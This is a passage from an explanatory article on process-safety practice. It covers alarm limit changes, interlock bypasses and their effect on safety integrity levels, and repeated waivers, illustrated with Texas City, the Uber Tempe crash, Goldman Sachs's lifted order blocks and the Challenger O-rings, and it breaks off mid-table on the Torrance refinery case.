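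Changes to an alarm setting go through management of change, like changes to equipment. Operators may still shelve an alarm, which silences it for a limited time. Shelving suits an alarm from a faulty thermometer that maintenance will replace that afternoon. A shift that shelves the same alarm every night has in effect removed it, so someone should review the list of shelved alarms.

The standards also call for audits, and exida says one purpose of these is to find changes that bypassed the approval process. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) links differences in settings between operators to missing change procedures. Every change needs approval, so the only target for unauthorized changes that fits these rules is zero. A program can check this by comparing the live settings with the master database each night, much as CERN compares its beam-loss thresholds with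 a reference copy before it allows beam.

### Fifty hours in alarm at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, ran past an alarm limit while starting up a unit and overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Nobody had raised the limit, so comparing the settings would not have revealed a problem.

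The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The startup procedure called for filling to 50% of that span, and an alarm sounded at 72%. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reviewed computer records of the 19 startups from April 2000 to the day of the accident. The level passed the high alarm 65 times and stayed above it for more than 50 hours in total. In 15 startups it went beyond the gauge's range, where operators could no longer tell how much liquid the tower held. The pressure passed its alarm in 14 startups. Only one startup stayed within both the gauge's range and the pressure alarm, yet BP had neither investigated any of the 18 before the accident nor treated them as abnormal.

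The operators filled the tower high because the level swung widely during startups, and everyone on the unit knew that running the tower empty could damage the furnace. The low-level alarm sounded only nine times in the same records. Nobody had taught the operators what a high level could do, and BP's written safe limits for the tower didn't include a maximum level. Filling high reduced a risk they understood but increased one they didn't, which is a common route to what Vaughan calls normalization of deviance.

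On the last startup, the night crew filled the tower until the gauge read 99%. The high alarm came on at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later, so it could not warn operators that the level was still rising. A second, independent alarm failed to sound. During the morning, liquid flowed into the tower for three hours while none flowed out. By 1:04 p.m. the level was 158 feet, but the control screen showed 7.9 feet.

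The 18 uneventful startups were poor evidence of safety, because by the formula behind the rule of three they are compatible with a chance of up to 15% that the next one ends in disaster. The alarm records were much better evidence, and managers could have read them at any time. Engineers and supervisors told CSB that they were unaware of the deviations. BP had a program for reporting excursions beyond operating limits to management, but nobody had ever switched on its reporting feature, and it had no upper limit for this tower anyway.

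Similar gaps still turn up. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that Army safety staff had not recognized that helicopters routinely flew above the authorized route altitude. The Army had no program for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports. The altitude limit in this case had no alarm on it. The investigators' best-known count, reported by Flying magazine as "over 15,000 near misses" in about three years, covers aircraft passing close to each other for any reason.

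### An alarm without an action

An alarm that leaves time to respond helps only if the operator knows what to do. CSB (2025) investigated a fire at Marathon's renewable-fuel plant in Martinez, California, in November 2023. A valve left open let most of the diesel bypass a heater, so the heater's tubes overheated. Alarms came on at 790 °F (421 °C) at about 11:30 p.m. and at 1,100 °F (593 °C) 15 minutes later. The tubes were designed for at most 1,120 °F. One ruptured at 12:21 a.m., 36 minutes after the second alarm. By then, two readings had passed 1,700 °F.

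The board operators could have shut the heater down from the control room in that time. But Marathon's policy was to respond to these alarms by troubleshooting, and none of them required a shutdown. As part of the troubleshooting, a worker eventually went to the side of the heater to close burner valves by hand, and the fire burned more than 80% of his body. CSB recommended that Marathon specify the response to each of these alarms in advance, including when to stop troubleshooting and move people away.

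High-temperature alarms had also sounded eight days earlier, for the same reason. A supervisor mistakenly scanned the outside of the heater with an infrared camera and found it 300 to 400 °F cooler than the sensor readings, so technical staff concluded that the sensors might have failed. Someone has to check a sensor against a measurement of the same thing before anyone raises its alarm limit because it is "always wrong."

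A caramel-coloring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had the reverse problem, a written action with no alarm. According to the CSB's 2026 report on the 2024 explosion there, the procedure told staff to evacuate as a reactor's pressure approached its safe limit of 75 pounds per square inch. The pressure reached 75, but no alarm sounded. Staff kept looking for the fault, and the reactor burst about three and a half minutes later. Even if an alarm had sounded at 75 and staff had left at once, they would have had little more time than the 412 °C setting leaves in the invented reactor.

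Too many alarms can also be dangerous, so some need to be removed and some limits need to be widened. Before a fatal fire at another BP refinery, in Ohio in 2022, more than 3,700 alarms went off in 12 hours, or about five a minute. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the CSB found that the alarms distracted the operators and delayed their responses to the critical ones.

### Hospitals that widened their limits

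Hospitals have measured the benefit of wider limits more often than refineries have, because bedside monitors produce many alarms that need no action. *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection*, a systematic review, describes a hospital study in which patients wore monitors that tracked their vital signs continuously. Every few days, staff reviewed and modeled the alarm data, then asked clinical managers whether a wider limit would cut the alarms substantially and still catch a patient who was getting worse. Alarms fell by 82%, from 11.41 to 2.01 per patient per day. In another study in the review, false alarms fell by 90% after staff adjusted the thresholds.

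Both figures measure only alarm noise. In the first study, the evidence that the wider limits still caught deterioration is the managers' judgment, which is weaker than a count of missed cases. A fall in alarms was also almost guaranteed, because oxygen readings cluster around the threshold, as temperatures do under a good controller. A small change in the threshold therefore removes many alarms. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, a study of patients monitored at home, found that lowering the oxygen threshold from 92% to 91% removed a third of the periods that contained an alarm.

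The same paper cites earlier work in which lowering the limit from 90% to 88% removed 45% of alarms and lowering it to 85% removed 61%. The last three points therefore removed only another 16% of the original alarms, and of all the alarms removed, those were for the patients with the least oxygen.

Which remedy works best depends on the signal. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated the largest possible effect of several changes from recorded alarms:

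| Alarm | Wider limit | Reduction from wider limit | Reduction from a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% |
| Low blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% |
| Slow heartbeat | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 8% | 55% |

Most of the slow-heartbeat alarms were evidently brief, so a delay would remove them, while a lower limit would mainly postpone the serious ones. The study calls the safety of the wider limits debatable. It cites a survey in which anesthesiologists, on average, considered limits of 88% for oxygen, 86 mmHg for blood pressure and 48 beats per minute for heart rate reasonable. The proposed oxygen limit matches their view, but the existing heart rate limit is already looser than they wanted, and the proposal loosens it further. Clinicians differ on blood pressure, since those in a second survey, in a cardiac unit, said they would intervene at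 70 mmHg.

Wider limits don't always restore attention. Staff who hear too many needless alarms tend to stop responding, a problem called alarm fatigue. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default limits and a standard training session were not enough to relieve it in an intensive care unit. Nurses who have learned to ignore a monitor may not trust it again after only a brief drop in alarms.

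### Telling a nuisance from a warning

The best evidence about a change to an alarm limit is the alarms it would silence, and most plants already have these on record. For the reactor, an engineer would find every time in the past year that the temperature peaked between 405 and 412 °C and check what the operator did. Suppose there were 250 such peaks, and the temperature came back down by itself in 246 of them, while the operator closed a valve in the other four. The 246 are a good argument for a delay or a deadband. In the other four, an alarm set at 412 °C would have alerted the operator seven minutes later. If operators have stopped responding to the alarm, there are no actions to review, and the engineer has to ask instead what would have happened in each case without the controller.

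It also matters whether the target stays the same when the alarm limit changes. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes how a unit at the Mayo Clinic tried new oxygen alarm limits and delays while keeping the babies' target range at 90 to 95%. Staff tested each combination for 30 patient-days, recording the alarms per patient-hour and the share of time that babies spent in the target range. They also checked bedside monitors on randomly chosen shifts to confirm that the test settings were in use. If alarms fall and time in range holds steady, the change has removed noise, but if time in range falls too, the old alarms were helping to keep babies in range.

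That comparison doesn't work for a reactor whose controller limit has just gone up, because the target has moved along with the alarm. The plant can instead compare how often the temperature comes within 5 degrees of the trip before and after the change, since the trip temperature has stayed the same.

Sometimes reviewers find that nobody could act in time at any setting operators would tolerate. Deleting the alarm is then safer than leaving it at 412 °C, because the next hazard study would have to show that the trip is reliable enough by itself. Leaving it is tempting because it is quiet at that setting and still appears in the hazard study as a safeguard.

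## Bypassing an interlock

A hazard study rates the reactor's trip by one number, its probability of failure on demand, which is 1% in this invented example. A demand is an occasion when the temperature reaches 415 °C and the trip has to act.

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, uses this number to sort safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). Downes and Goteti (2018), in *Using Process Historian Data to Understand and Assure Barriers*, give the ranges:

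| Level | Share of demands on which the function fails | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | below 0.01% | more than 10,000 |

A function belongs in the table only while it is switched on. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2021) gives several names for switching one off, including impairing, jumpering (wiring around a device) and, for alarms, suppression. During a bypass, the function fails on every demand.

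### What 88 hours of bypass cost

Take a SIL 2 function that fails on 0.5% of demands, and suppose staff bypass it for 1% of the year, or 88 hours. If demands arrive evenly through the year, 99% of them find the function on and 1% find it off. Overall it fails on

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.5%

of demands, which is SIL 1 performance, a full grade worse. A better function loses more. One that fails on only 0.05% of demands, which is SIL 3, would fail on about 1.05% with the same bypass and drop two grades. A plant that bypasses its trips this much gets little from buying more reliable ones.

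Demands may not arrive evenly, though. If they are five times as likely during the bypass, those 88 hours count as 5% of the year against 99% for the rest, so they contain 5/104, or 4.8%, of all demands. The function then fails on

0.952 × 0.5% + 0.048 × 100% = 5.3%

of demands, more than ten times its rated figure. To stay within SIL 2, staff could bypass this function for about 44 hours a year if demands came evenly, but for only about 9 hours if they were five times as likely during the bypass.

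A factor of five is easy to reach, because crews most want a bypass when the process runs near its trip. Suppose 1 disturbance in 100 heats the invented reactor by 15 degrees or more, and 5 in 100 heat it by 10 degrees or more. At 400 °C, 1 disturbance in 100 reaches the trip. If the crew runs the reactor at 405 °C for a week to catch up on orders, 5 in 100 do. A thermometer that reads a few degrees high is also more likely to cause a false trip that week, so the crew has more reason to ask for a bypass when the trip is more likely to be needed.

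A suspected instrument fault can have the same effect. A crew that bypasses a trip because it believes the thermometer is wrong may be making the same mistake as Marathon's staff, and switching off the trip during the temperature rise it is meant to stop. A planned test has the opposite effect, because the crew can schedule it for a quiet day, at hours when the trip is less likely than usual to be needed.

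Whether a bypass makes sense can depend on how much more likely demands on the trip are during the repair. Suppose the invented reactor's trip needs an 88-hour repair. Stopping the plant for that long would lose about $700,000 at $8,000 an hour. With the alarm at 405 °C, the trip faces about 0.2 demands a year. If demands come evenly through the year, the bypass adds about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious accident. At $200 million an accident, the added risk costs $0.4 million on average, so continuing to run looks cheaper. If demands are five times as likely during the repair, the average cost rises to $2.0 million and stopping is much cheaper. Stopping becomes the cheaper choice once demands are about 1.8 times as likely as usual, and few crews could rule out such an increase during an upset.

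### What the standard requires

IEC 61511, as quoted by Schneider Electric, which sells safety controllers, allows a plant to keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. The plant must review these instructions regularly and train operators on every bypass switch in their area.

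Having a person watch the reactor's temperature as a substitute during the 88 hours would cut the $2.0 million to about $0.2 million if that person caught nine demands in ten. But this person can't be the operator who already answers the 405 °C alarm. The figure of 0.2 demands a year assumes that the operator stops most temperature rises before they reach the trip, so using the same person as the substitute would count the same protection twice.

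Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes how a Total refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, put such rules into practice. Before the revision, operators often lacked information about what a trip protected against, and paper copies of the bypass form at different desks could show different statuses. Deshpande also lists a culture focused on throughput among the usual obstacles. The refinery replaced the paper with an electronic form and built a database that shows the hazard, other layers of protection and substitute measures for each safety function.

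The paper's example is a gasoline tank that could overfill and catch fire. Before bypassing a faulty automatic shutoff, the operator confirms that the instrument is at fault and the tank isn't really full. During the bypass, the operator checks that the right tank is filling, compares the rise in level with the flow, and makes sure the batch will fit. A fault alarm on either level instrument stops the filling.

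A supervisor, or an operator the supervisor authorizes, has to sign that the substitute measures are in place. The form stays posted at the control panel, and each shift logs the bypass and tells the next shift about it. After 60 hours, or five shifts, the bypass needs a new authorization for extended use, and after that it needs a longer-term fix through management of change.

Two parts of the form are weaker. A shift supervisor can authorize both the first 60 hours and the extension, so nobody outside the shift has to agree until the plant designs the longer-term fix. The time limit also applies to each bypass separately, with no cap on the yearly total. A single 60-hour bypass without a substitute would already raise the function's average probability of failure on demand for the year from 0.5% to 1.2%, which is outside SIL 2.

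Some trips are already active when a unit is cold or empty, so staff must bypass them to start it. Total exempts these bypasses from its risk assessment form but requires the crew to remove them as soon as conditions are stable. It reasons that the startup procedure already contains the necessary precautions. That reasoning depends on crews following the procedure, which they rarely did at Texas City.

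Removing a bypass needs its own test. After replacing the reactor's thermometer, the crew would compare the new one's reading with another instrument's, take off the bypass, and confirm on the trip's display that the signal is live. Otherwise the log may list the trip as restored when a wire is still disconnected. *You Have SIS Bypassed Right Now and Don't Know It* (2021), a conference paper on safety instrumented systems, warns that maintenance and operating work often bypasses devices by accident in the field, where the control-room operator can't see it.

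### How long bypasses last

Published measurements are scarce. Downes and Goteti, who work for Honeywell, searched the operating records of ten distillation columns at the company's plants. Each column has an interlock that shuts off its heat when the pressure gets too high. Over more than three and a half years, the interlocks were bypassed for a total of about 24 hours, which left them available more than 99.9% of the time. Even if all 24 hours had been on one interlock, it would have been off for 0.08% of the period, far less than the 1% in the example.

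Whether 24 hours is good depends on how much bypass time the plant should expect. *SIS Bypass Activity Metrics*, by the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives a way to calculate this. If each instrument fails once in 20 years and a repair takes 72 hours, 100 instruments should need 360 hours of bypass a year. A plant that records more has instruments that fail more often than assumed, repairs that take longer, or bypasses that nobody should have allowed.

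On those assumptions, one instrument would need about 13 hours over three and a half years, and ten would need about 126. Downes and Goteti don't make clear whether their 24 hours is the total for all ten columns or the time for each. If it is the total, it is about a fifth of the expected time, and if it is the time for each, it is nearly twice the expected time. The units were also new, and the company was already watching its interlocks closely, so an older plant might do worse. A plant's records also miss any bypass that doesn't change a recorded signal. For example, a hand valve left closed between a vessel and its pressure sensor may produce a reading that looks steady and normal.

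### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was developing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), two design choices, made for different reasons, had weakened the car's emergency braking.

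The first concerned Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies' stated reasons were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. They did not cite avoiding false stops.

Uber made the second choice, which applied to its own braking, because of false stops. When the system found that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

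The sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time. It recognized the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. By the recorded speeds, the car covered about 19 of its last 22 meters while the braking was on hold, and it hit her at 39 mph. The one-second delay used up most of the time left to brake, whereas the two-minute delay on the reactor's alarm did no harm because there were two minutes to spare.

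The operator in the driver's seat was the substitute protection. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing cameras.

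Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British research center, repeated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

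The NTSB attributes the decision to shut down Volvo's systems to Uber, although Volvo had made it possible. It found that Uber removed a layer of protection without replacing everything that layer could do. US safety standards did not require the systems, so Uber broke no standard by switching them off. Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager, with no experience in safety management, and the group had no safety department. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

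By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency, and Volvo's braking stayed on. The incompatibility that had justified the bypass took less than nine months to fix. Before the crash, reviewers could have asked how long the fix would take and set the bypass to expire by that date.

### Goldman Sachs's lifted blocks

The company in Tempe had designed the bypass into its cars, but at Goldman Sachs one employee made the decision within minutes. On August 20, 2013, a software configuration error at the bank turned thousands of tentative options orders, meant to stay inside the firm until they matched a client's order, into live orders priced at $1. About 16,000 went out to exchanges in less than an hour. Goldman's system automatically blocked outgoing messages when they came too fast, but the employee lifted several of these blocks. According to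 SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, staff did so repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards.

The US securities regulator, the SEC (2015), found that the bank had not properly circulated its policies on these blocks and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand the policies. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), a Reuters report, adds that the employee believed he had the authority and that no one objected. He worked in a monitoring unit called Mission Control. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that nobody had told the unit about the new system the bank had switched on the day before, and that he did not get authorization from the options traders.

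The regulator found that one person made the decision, but held the firm responsible for leaving that person unsure of the rules. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It lost about $38 million on the trades, and could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not canceled many of them or adjusted their prices.

Bypassing an interlock because it has tripped is the extreme case of the earlier calculation. Every erroneous order sent while the blocks were lifted was a demand on a function that was off, so the blocks' reliability no longer mattered. Total's procedure forbids a bypass during any upset whose cause is unknown, so under it the employee would have had to find out why the messages were coming so fast. A block based on message counts can also stop legitimate orders on a busy morning, so somebody must be able to lift it. But an employee who looked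 at the orders would have seen thousands priced at $1.

The SEC also found that the price checks Goldman used before the market opened were unreasonably wide, and that limits like those it used during regular hours would have stopped thousands of the orders. As in Rasmussen's account of drift, a person who lifted one defense was relying on another that was already weak before that morning.

### When false trips are the greater danger

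Uber had reason to worry about false stops, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't attribute any of these to false braking, so they don't show how much false stops would increase that risk. The board accepted that a short delay can be technically reasonable in a system that is still making mistakes. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking when it could only soften a collision.

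A false trip shuts a unit down unnecessarily, and restarting it is dangerous, as Texas City showed. Downes and Goteti describe analyzers at Honeywell that were supposed to detect leaking tubes in heat exchangers. In five weeks, six analyzers caused 30 trips. Tests or inspections after each trip found no leak, and the tubes turned out to be much more reliable than the analyzers.

Whether such an interlock does more harm than good depends on how often it is needed. Suppose each restart carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident. At Honeywell's rate, the analyzers would cause about 300 restarts a year and add about 3 percentage points to the yearly risk. If a leak happens once in 500 years and causes a serious accident one time in ten, the analyzers guard against a yearly risk of only 0.02%, so the unit would be safer without them. Even if the invented reactor's trip activated falsely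 six times a year, it would add only 0.06 percentage points, and it would prevent almost all of the 0.2 accidents a year that the conditions it guards against would otherwise cause.

A high rate of false trips is a good reason to change the interlock, and sometimes to remove it, after a review that compares both risks. Leaving it in place and bypassing it whenever it becomes a nuisance is worse, because the hazard study would still count protection that is often missing. Honeywell's teams went back to look for a different safeguard. False trips also lead crews to expect the next trip to be false. Under Total's procedure, operators must not assume an instrument is faulty, whatever its history, until other signs confirm it.

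The plant can often reduce false trips without giving up protection by adding sensors. Suppose one thermometer misses 1% of real demands and causes a false trip once in ten years. If either of two thermometers can trip the reactor, they miss a demand only when both fail, which happens 0.01% of the time, but false trips double to one every five years. The analyzers worked this way in pairs. If the trip instead requires any two of three thermometers to agree, it misses 0.03% of demands, and a false trip requires a second fault while the first is awaiting repair. If repairs take three days, that happens about once in 2,000 years. Real figures would be worse, because one cause, such as a deposit building up on all three, can affect them together. But three thermometers also let the crew take one out for repair while the other two still protect the reactor, so the plant seldom needs to bypass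 the trip.

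## Granting and renewing an exception

When a repair takes longer than a bypass is allowed to last, the crew of the hypothetical reactor needs a written exception to keep running. The manager who signs the first one will probably study it, because the request is unusual. By the fifth request, the plant has run for months with the bypass in place and no accident, and refusing would mean stopping production over something everyone is used to.

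The best-documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

The shuttle's two boosters were stacks of steel segments filled with solid fuel. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, a primary rubber O-ring was supposed to keep the burning gas inside, and a secondary ring was its backup. A similar pair sealed the nozzle joint, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from heat. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

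Tests from 1977 onward showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, which could cause the secondary ring to lose contact. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as lacking a dependable backup, meaning that a single failed seal could destroy the shuttle. The program's rules required a backup, but in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, a senior NASA official signed a waiver of that requirement for the joint. Two NASA managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied.

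The waiver dealt with the missing backup, but NASA also had to decide, flight by flight, how much damage to the rings it would accept.

| Flight | Damage found afterwards | Reason for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | None given; the next launch review did not consider the damage |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | The calculated worst case was 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in the laboratory |
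| January 1985 | Soot got past primary rings, and a secondary ring showed heat damage for the first time | The exposure was short, and there was a secondary ring |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring lost 0.032 inches | A weak leak check had probably hidden a bad seal, so later nozzles would get a stronger check |

The 1984 decision left a margin of 0.005 inches between the calculated worst-case damage to a ring and the damage a ring had taken in a laboratory test and still sealed. A later test widened the margin by showing that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. But the damage in April 1985 was almost twice the calculated worst case, because the calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal.

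Each decision also supported the next. When the January 1985 damage reached NASA's top review, a one-page chart listed the risk as acceptable, citing the 1984 review. The chart also relied on the secondary ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

The leak check was making the damage more common. Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to confirm that they sealed. The air could blow small holes in the putty, and during launch each hole directed a jet of hot gas at the primary ring. When technicians tested field joints at 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, inspectors found damage in only one field joint in nine flights. After NASA raised the pressure to 200, more than half of the flights had field joint damage. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased. Both organizations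 knew this but kept the higher pressure because a weaker test might miss a ring that didn't seal.

### Six recorded waivers, and a seventh without a record

In July 1985, after engineers took apart the damaged nozzle joint, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. A 1980 NASA letter defines a launch constraint as an open problem that blocks launch until staff fix it or have enough reason to conclude that it will not happen on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint before every launch.

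The commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight, which matches the launches it listed: one in July, one in August, two in October, one in November and one in January. Five of the six flights returned with heat marks or worse on at least one O-ring. Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had also waived the constraint for Challenger's last flight, which would make seven, but no record of that waiver exists.

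The record is missing because of a clerical error. In December 1985 a NASA engineering director wanted long-open problems closed, and Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem while Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed closing it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy says he rejected the request. Staff nevertheless marked the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch, so the constraint didn't come up in the final reviews.

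The first waiver rested on a reasonable argument. The damaged nozzle joint had passed a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which the putty can hide a bad seal, and a check at 200 would have exposed the fault. But on the fifth flight under the waivers, hot gas again got past a primary ring in a nozzle joint, and this joint had passed the 200-pound check. That was a reason to reconsider the argument, yet the commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any launch-review briefing.

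The constraint also didn't apply to field joints, the type that failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not placed a constraint on them too. He replied that erosion of a primary ring was familiar by then, while erosion of a secondary ring was new. The commission objected that if only damage outside past experience is tracked, a serious problem stops being tracked once it has happened often enough.

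On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. The managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged field joints and saw no pattern. Among all the earlier flights, all four at 63 °F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 °F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The temperature at liftoff was 36 °F (2 °C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

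### Vaughan's definition

In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), Diane Vaughan describes checking the three most controversial rule violations in the commission's report against NASA's own documents. She had expected to find misconduct, but after about a year of work she found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules.

The waivers are Vaughan's clearest example. Members of the commission used "waive" to mean "ignore," but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette and was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the boosters' charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle and traced them to a NASA procedure that predated the first flight. It required engineers to decide whether the risks remaining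 after all their precautions were acceptable.

She reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters and found a sequence of five steps that kept repeating:

1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They officially acknowledge it as a danger.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns.

After the safe return, the accepted damage becomes a precedent, and the next review compares new damage with the last accepted damage instead of the original design. Vaughan calls this repeating sequence normalization of deviance. An outsider who compares the latest damage with the original standard can see the deviance, but the people inside believe they are conforming. She told Discover, in *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, that NASA's staff had come to believe it would be safe to fly if they did everything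 possible and followed all the rules.

People often use the term more loosely, for any bad habit that has not yet caused harm. The operators at Texas City, who kept filling the tower past its alarm, fit only this looser meaning, since nobody reviewed or approved what they did. The difference affects the remedy, because stricter enforcement might have helped at Texas City but would have changed little at NASA if the staff were already following the procedure.

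Vaughan gives three causes. The first is the repeating sequence, which produced a shared belief that the joint was safe. The second is pressure to save money and keep to the schedule, which engineers and managers saw as a normal part of the job. This resembles the economic pressure in Rasmussen's model of drift. One booster manager told her he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences." The third is that organizations lose information as they pass it upward. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

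The commission's evidence doesn't entirely support Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules. NASA required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the commission found that they had not. Mulloy told the commission that the test was whether new damage lay within experience and earlier analysis, but the 1980 letter sets a stricter test. Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers who opposed the last launch had accepted the risk on the earlier ones, while the commission's account is stronger on what senior managers never heard.

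### How people read a near miss

Experiments suggest that the fifth step would mislead people even without schedule pressure. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a mission's success, a near miss in which only luck prevented failure, or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed.

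Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies tested how learning about near misses affects people's choices. Participants read failure data about a hazard and chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who also read about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, but their estimates of the probability of failure had not necessarily changed. Asking people who renew an exception to estimate that probability may therefore not reveal how much more relaxed they have become.

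Later work found the same effect outside engineering, along with a way to reverse it. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes studies in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss, such as a house escaping damage only because of where the trees around it happened to stand. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risk if they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, and more care if they saw it as one that almost happened.

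Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers and from choices about imagined situations, and a field study points the other way. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research on two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, and the researchers found no sign that this made residents less willing to leave for Hurricane Fran. This may not be comparable to the case of an eroded O-ring, which involves physical damage rather than a false alarm.

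One safe flight should reassure engineers only slightly. Suppose they think a seal's chance of failing on each flight is either 1% or 10%, and consider the two equally likely, so their average estimate is 5.5%. A safe flight is slightly more likely if the chance is 1%, so the probability that the 1% figure is right rises from 50% to 52.4% (0.99 divided by 0.99 + 0.90). The average estimate falls only to 5.3%.

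Now suppose that inspectors find soot behind the ring after the same safe flight, and that soot appears there on one flight in two with a bad seal but one in twenty with a good seal. The probability that the seal is good drops to about 10%, and the estimated risk rises to 9.1%. The safe return is slightly reassuring on its own, but anyone who also knows about the soot should be alarmed.

### Torrance: an old exception for a changed plant

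On February 18, 2015, an explosion wrecked a pollution-control device at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (CSB, 2017) traces the explosion partly to an exception that managers had approved three years earlier for a similar job.

The accident happened in a catalytic cracker like the one at Burnaby. In these units, oil must never flow backwards into the air side. Two days earlier, vibration in a gas turbine called the expander had put the unit into a standby state. Two barriers then kept oil vapor away from the air side. One was a layer of catalyst powder on a closed valve. The other was steam, which was supposed to keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the distillation column, where the oil vapor was.

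Managers wanted workers to enter the expander and look for the fault. The refinery's safety rules normally required a solid metal plate in the pipe on each side before anyone went in, but the inlet pipe was hard to close off that way. In 2012, engineers facing a similar problem had written an exception, which the company called a variance, and the job had gone well. In 2015, one manager took the old variance to five others individually for approval, without a formal meeting, and nobody analyzed whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012.

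| Condition | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
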